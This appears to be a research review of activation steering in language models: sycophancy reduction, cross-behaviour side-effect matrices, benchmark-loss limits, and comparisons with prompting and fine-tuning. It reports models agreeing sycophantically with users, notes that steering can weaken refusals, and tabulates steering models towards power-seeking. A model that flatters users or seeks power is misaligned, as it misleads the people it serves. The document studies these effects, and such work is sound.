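Tests of sycophancy usually check whether the model agrees less with users' opinions. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, also checks whether it still agrees when the user is right. For each of 25 topics, a user gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct an opinion in one conversation and the opposite opinion in another. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably deferring to the user. Testing only one side can make a stable preference look like deference. For example, the model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but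 it rejected the reverse about as often.

Buchan used a mean-difference vector that pointed from agreeing answers towards disagreeing ones, and added it at layer 8. Before steering, the model was sycophantic on seven topics, agreeing with statements from both sides 93% of the time on average. At a strength of 1, it agreed 33% of the time on these topics and 78% of the time with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. At a strength of 2, the figures were 9% and 72%, and agreement with true statements was about a fifth lower than before steering. The model had agreed with the matching false statements less than 6% of the time before steering, so a test using only false statements would not have shown this drop.

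The vector reduced agreement much more on sycophantic topics than on facts, so Buchan's conclusion that it did so "indiscriminately" is too strong. Among statements the model had accepted about equally often, steering cut agreement by 89% on sycophantic topics and by 14% on facts. A random direction produced a gap of only 7 points on a subset of the statements, so the difference came from the vector.

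Buchan built the vector by contrasting agreement with disagreement on every kind of statement, including true ones, so some loss of factual agreement was likely. Factual and sycophantic agreement lay in different sets of directions in the model's activations, but the vector overlapped about equally with both. A vector built to separate them might therefore do less harm. Encouragingly, Aamir and Bin Adil report that the role vectors Kelkar and colleagues used against sycophancy preserved accuracy when the user was correct.

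The effect of steering on agreement with true statements also depended on the prompt. The original prompt told the model to talk like a friend having a casual conversation. Under a neutral prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5%, so there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Steering at a strength of 1 still cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a fall of 3% under the casual prompt. That contrast may be exaggerated, because the fall under the casual prompt appeared larger in the strength sweep. Still, a developer who always left this vector on would make the model less likely to agree with true statements in conversations where steering had no benefit.

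These results all come from one model. On Mistral-7B, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too small a drop to test its side effects usefully.

### Measuring effects across 67 behaviours

Buchan's test finds a side effect that the researcher already suspects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) searched more widely, across 67 behaviours such as taking the initiative, explaining in depth and refusing. They built a mean-difference vector for each behaviour, steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with one vector at a time, and had a judge model score every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

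A behaviour can only change where it has a chance to appear, so the 96 prompts covered six kinds of request, including coding problems, angry customers and borderline harmful questions. For each vector, the researchers found the range of coefficients that produced no degenerate text, tried five values within it and generated four answers per prompt at each value. They fitted a straight line to the scores for every prompt. The average slope, M_ij, is the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j per unit of the coefficient. Multiplying it by the width of the range, w_i, gives the total effect:

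Δ_ij = w_i M_ij.

For example, if the slope is 0.05 and the range is 6 units wide, behaviour j changes by 0.3 points. Together, these effects form the cross-effect matrix. Vectors that failed to change their own behaviour didn't count as sources of side effects, which left 52 vectors on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen.

Steering one behaviour caused statistically significant changes in about 22 to 33 others on average, or 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest was more than a full point. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine.

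A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Steering that makes a model elaborate more also tends to make it show more initiative and explain in more depth, and steering towards brevity does the reverse. Answer length alone explained at most 19% of the effects. About half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed the main pattern, so a developer can't avoid side effects just by controlling how much the model elaborates.

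Steering towards trait A often affects trait B differently from how steering towards B affects A. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity between the traits' vectors can't predict these opposite effects, because it is the same in both orders. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23%.

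Steering a model for a harmless purpose, such as a particular output style, can also weaken its refusals. Ong and colleagues found that a steering vector isn't necessarily safe just because it has low similarity to the refusal direction.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring a full matrix took about 128,000 answers per model. Ong and colleagues tried to predict it from fewer than 2,100 unsteered answers. They trained a linear map, W, to predict the activations at a later layer from those at the steering layer, and a probe, r_j, to detect each behaviour at that later layer. Their forecast for steering behaviour i and measuring behaviour j is

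r_jᵀWv_i.

The map estimates what the vector becomes by the later layer, and the probe measures how much of behaviour j is in the result. Swapping the two behaviours can change the forecast's sign, because the forecast uses a vector for one and a probe for the other.

They tested the forecasts on behaviours left out of the tuning, and only on the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The table shows the range of rank correlations between predicted and measured effects across the three models and two ways of leaving behaviours out.

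| Method | Correlation with measured effects |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| Map and probe | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Repeating the measurement on other prompts | 0.79 to 0.91 |

The forecasts were better at predicting whether a behaviour would rise or fall. Among the tenth of effects they predicted to be largest, they got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The average sensitivity of the affected behaviour predicted the size of an effect better than the forecasts did.

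The forecasts' correlations of below 0.4 are modest when repeated measurements correlate at 0.8 or more, although Ong and colleagues call side effects "remarkably forecastable". The forecasts could help a developer decide what to test first, but can't replace the tests. The matrix also depends heavily on the judge. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced the matrix's ordering on only four of 15 prominent behaviours.

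### Steering within a limit on lost ability

A developer can also decide in advance how large a drop in benchmark scores to accept. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose coefficients this way for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The limit was a drop of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks (MMLU, a science exam and a test of common sense). A coefficient qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stayed within the limit on all three. Raj then took the qualifying coefficient with the largest effect on the behaviour and tested it unchanged on new questions.

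Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions gave 56 cases. Under the 1-point limit, 24 cases allowed any steering, and nine of these passed on new questions for both the behaviour and the benchmarks. Under the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 passed, and under the 5-point limit, 43 of 56 did. The 1-point limit is hard to pass partly because each benchmark had only 1,172 to 1,500 new questions, so chance can move a score by about a point. The effect on behaviour held up much better on new questions than the benchmark scores did.

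The 3-point limit did not cover abilities outside the three benchmarks. With the coefficients chosen under that limit, accuracy on grade-school maths fell by 10.2 points on average, more than three times the limit. However, that test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%.

Raj had measured behaviour with two-option questions, and some of the effects didn't carry over to free writing. A judge scored answers to 24 open prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4. Sycophancy changed as intended, scoring 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination scored 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so the vector meant to reduce it seems to have slightly increased it.

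### Prompting as a baseline

The simplest alternative to steering is to ask for the behaviour in a prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including prompts, LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning. Any activation method that produced a stronger effect than a prompt also had larger side effects.

The targets were 500 concepts, mostly topics rather than character traits. A judge scored from 0 to 2 how clearly each answer expressed the concept. The side-effect score combines 11 measures:

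- relevance to the user's request, and fluency
- language understanding, knowledge, mathematics and following precise instructions
- truthfulness, and two measures of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones

For each measure, the researchers divided the loss relative to the unsteered model by the width of the scale, then averaged the 11 results to get the composite. Suppose fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on its 2-point scale, a loss of 0.20. Knowledge falls from 60% to 55%, a loss of 0.05, and compliance with harmful requests falls from 10% to 6%, a gain of 0.04. If nothing else changes, the composite is (0.20 + 0.05 − 0.04)/11, or 0.019. An improvement on one measure can therefore hide a loss on another, and even a serious loss on one measure has little effect on the average.

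The strongest activation method tested was the one from *Steer Like the LLM*, applied at every layer. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points, more than the prompt did, with a composite side effect of 0.12. A developer who needs more of a behaviour than a prompt can produce may accept side effects larger than the prompt's.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the result depended on weighting the measures equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method had both a stronger effect and a lower composite than the prompt. When every set of weights was equally likely, no other method did in over 99.8% of draws, and this held for both models. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, that share dropped to 88.6% on the smaller model and 92.1% on the larger one. The prompt's position therefore depends little on the weights, though this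 check kept the same 11 measures and scaling.

The ranking of the other methods is less certain because the measures rank them differently. Refusal of harmless requests was weakly or negatively correlated with most of the other measures. For a developer who cares mainly about one kind of harm, the measure of that harm is more useful than the composite.

Other results on topics agree with this one. Xenos and colleagues tested their vectors on the steering benchmark from which Yang and colleagues took their procedure. The vectors beat every other activation method, but prompting was still stronger. Steering may compare better with prompting on character traits, since Bas and Novak found that it was about as strong for personality, though its output was much less coherent.

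Side effects also grew when the user wrote in another language. On the smaller model, a mean-difference vector brought out the target concept about as strongly in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages. With the prompt, the loss rose less, from 0.11 to 0.20.

### Weights and activations at similar strength

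Yang and colleagues didn't match the methods on strength, but some produced similar gains. The table groups these methods, using results from Gemma-2-2B with English prompts. All figures are on 2-point scales.

| Method | Where the change sits | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Neither | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Trained vector | Activations | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
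| LoRA adapter | Weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Network that alters activations | Activations | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Full fine-tuning | Weights | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Low-rank activation adapter | Activations | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

LoRA had smaller side effects than the activation network, but the low-rank activation adapter had smaller side effects than full fine-tuning, which was tested on only 13 concepts rather than 50. The most informative comparison is between LoRA and the activation adapter, because they had the same rank, layers, training data and learning rate and differed mainly in whether they changed weights or activations. The adapter had somewhat larger side effects but also a somewhat stronger intended effect, so the comparison doesn't suggest that changing either weights or activations is inherently safer.

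Xu and colleagues came closer to isolating the location. On two models, they changed a single layer by training one of its weight matrices, a LoRA adapter or a steering vector, and they could scale each change up or down after training. (Scaling the trained change to a weight matrix is weight arithmetic on a small part of the model.) They measured the results with a pair of opposite answers to the same prompt, such as a good and a bad restaurant review. If the model gives these answers probabilities P⁺ and P⁻, then

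preference = log(P⁺/P⁻) and utility = log[(P⁺ + P⁻)/(1 − P⁺ − P⁻)].

If both probabilities start at 0.2, preference is 0 and utility is −0.4. A strong change that moves them to 0.08 and 0.02 raises preference to 1.4 but lowers utility to −2.2, because the probability of other text rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Some of that text could be acceptable reviews, so this measure may overstate the damage.

All three methods gave similarly shaped curves as strength increased. Preference rose almost linearly and then levelled off, while utility peaked near zero strength and fell in both directions. The table shows judged scores at each method's chosen strength. The overall score for topics combines topic, relevance and fluency.

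| Change | Power-seeking (0–4), Gemma-2-9B | Power-seeking (0–4), Qwen2.5-7B | Topics, overall (0–2), Gemma-2-9B | Topics, overall (0–2), Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 2.24 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Trained weight matrix | 3.50 | 3.53 | 1.45 | 1.13 |
| Trained LoRA adapter | 3.41 | 3.05 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Trained vector | 3.30 | 3.58 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| Mean-difference vector | 2.95 | 3.17 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

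The trained vector did about as well as the weight changes on Gemma and better on Qwen. The mean-difference vector had the lowest overall score for topics on both models. How the researchers found the change therefore seems to have mattered more than whether they made it in the weights or the activations. But they compared the methods at different trait strengths, and they didn't measure side effects on other behaviours.

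*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering improved truthfulness more than LoRA did and reduced general ability less. LoRA reduced general ability further when it was trained on more examples. The researchers present this as a small case study using the small datasets typical of steering, so it is weak evidence about a well-resourced fine-tuning run.

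Even when methods are compared at equal coherence, their ranking can depend on the coherence level chosen. In *Steer Like the LLM*, a mean-difference vector on Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.8 for persona traits at a coherence of 80, while four kinds of trained vector scored 69.5 to 73.5. When the researchers instead matched every method to the coherence obtained with a steering prompt, the mean-difference vector scored 34.8 and the trained vectors 48.8 to 52.3.

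No published study seems to have compared run-time steering, weight arithmetic and fine-tuning on the same model at the same level of a character trait. A fair test would give every method the same examples and repeat the training runs. It would also match the methods' trait scores at several levels, because their ranking can reverse from one level to another.

Studies of side effects would also need a prompt as a baseline and a suitable random control. A random vector of the same length is a weak control because it may barely affect the model. *SteerCheck* (2026) recommends comparing the steering vector with random directions that change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Raj's vectors passed this harder test. They shifted the target behaviour by 12.4 points on average, while the matched random directions shifted it by almost nothing. The same control would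 work for weight changes, which have no steering vector to match in length.
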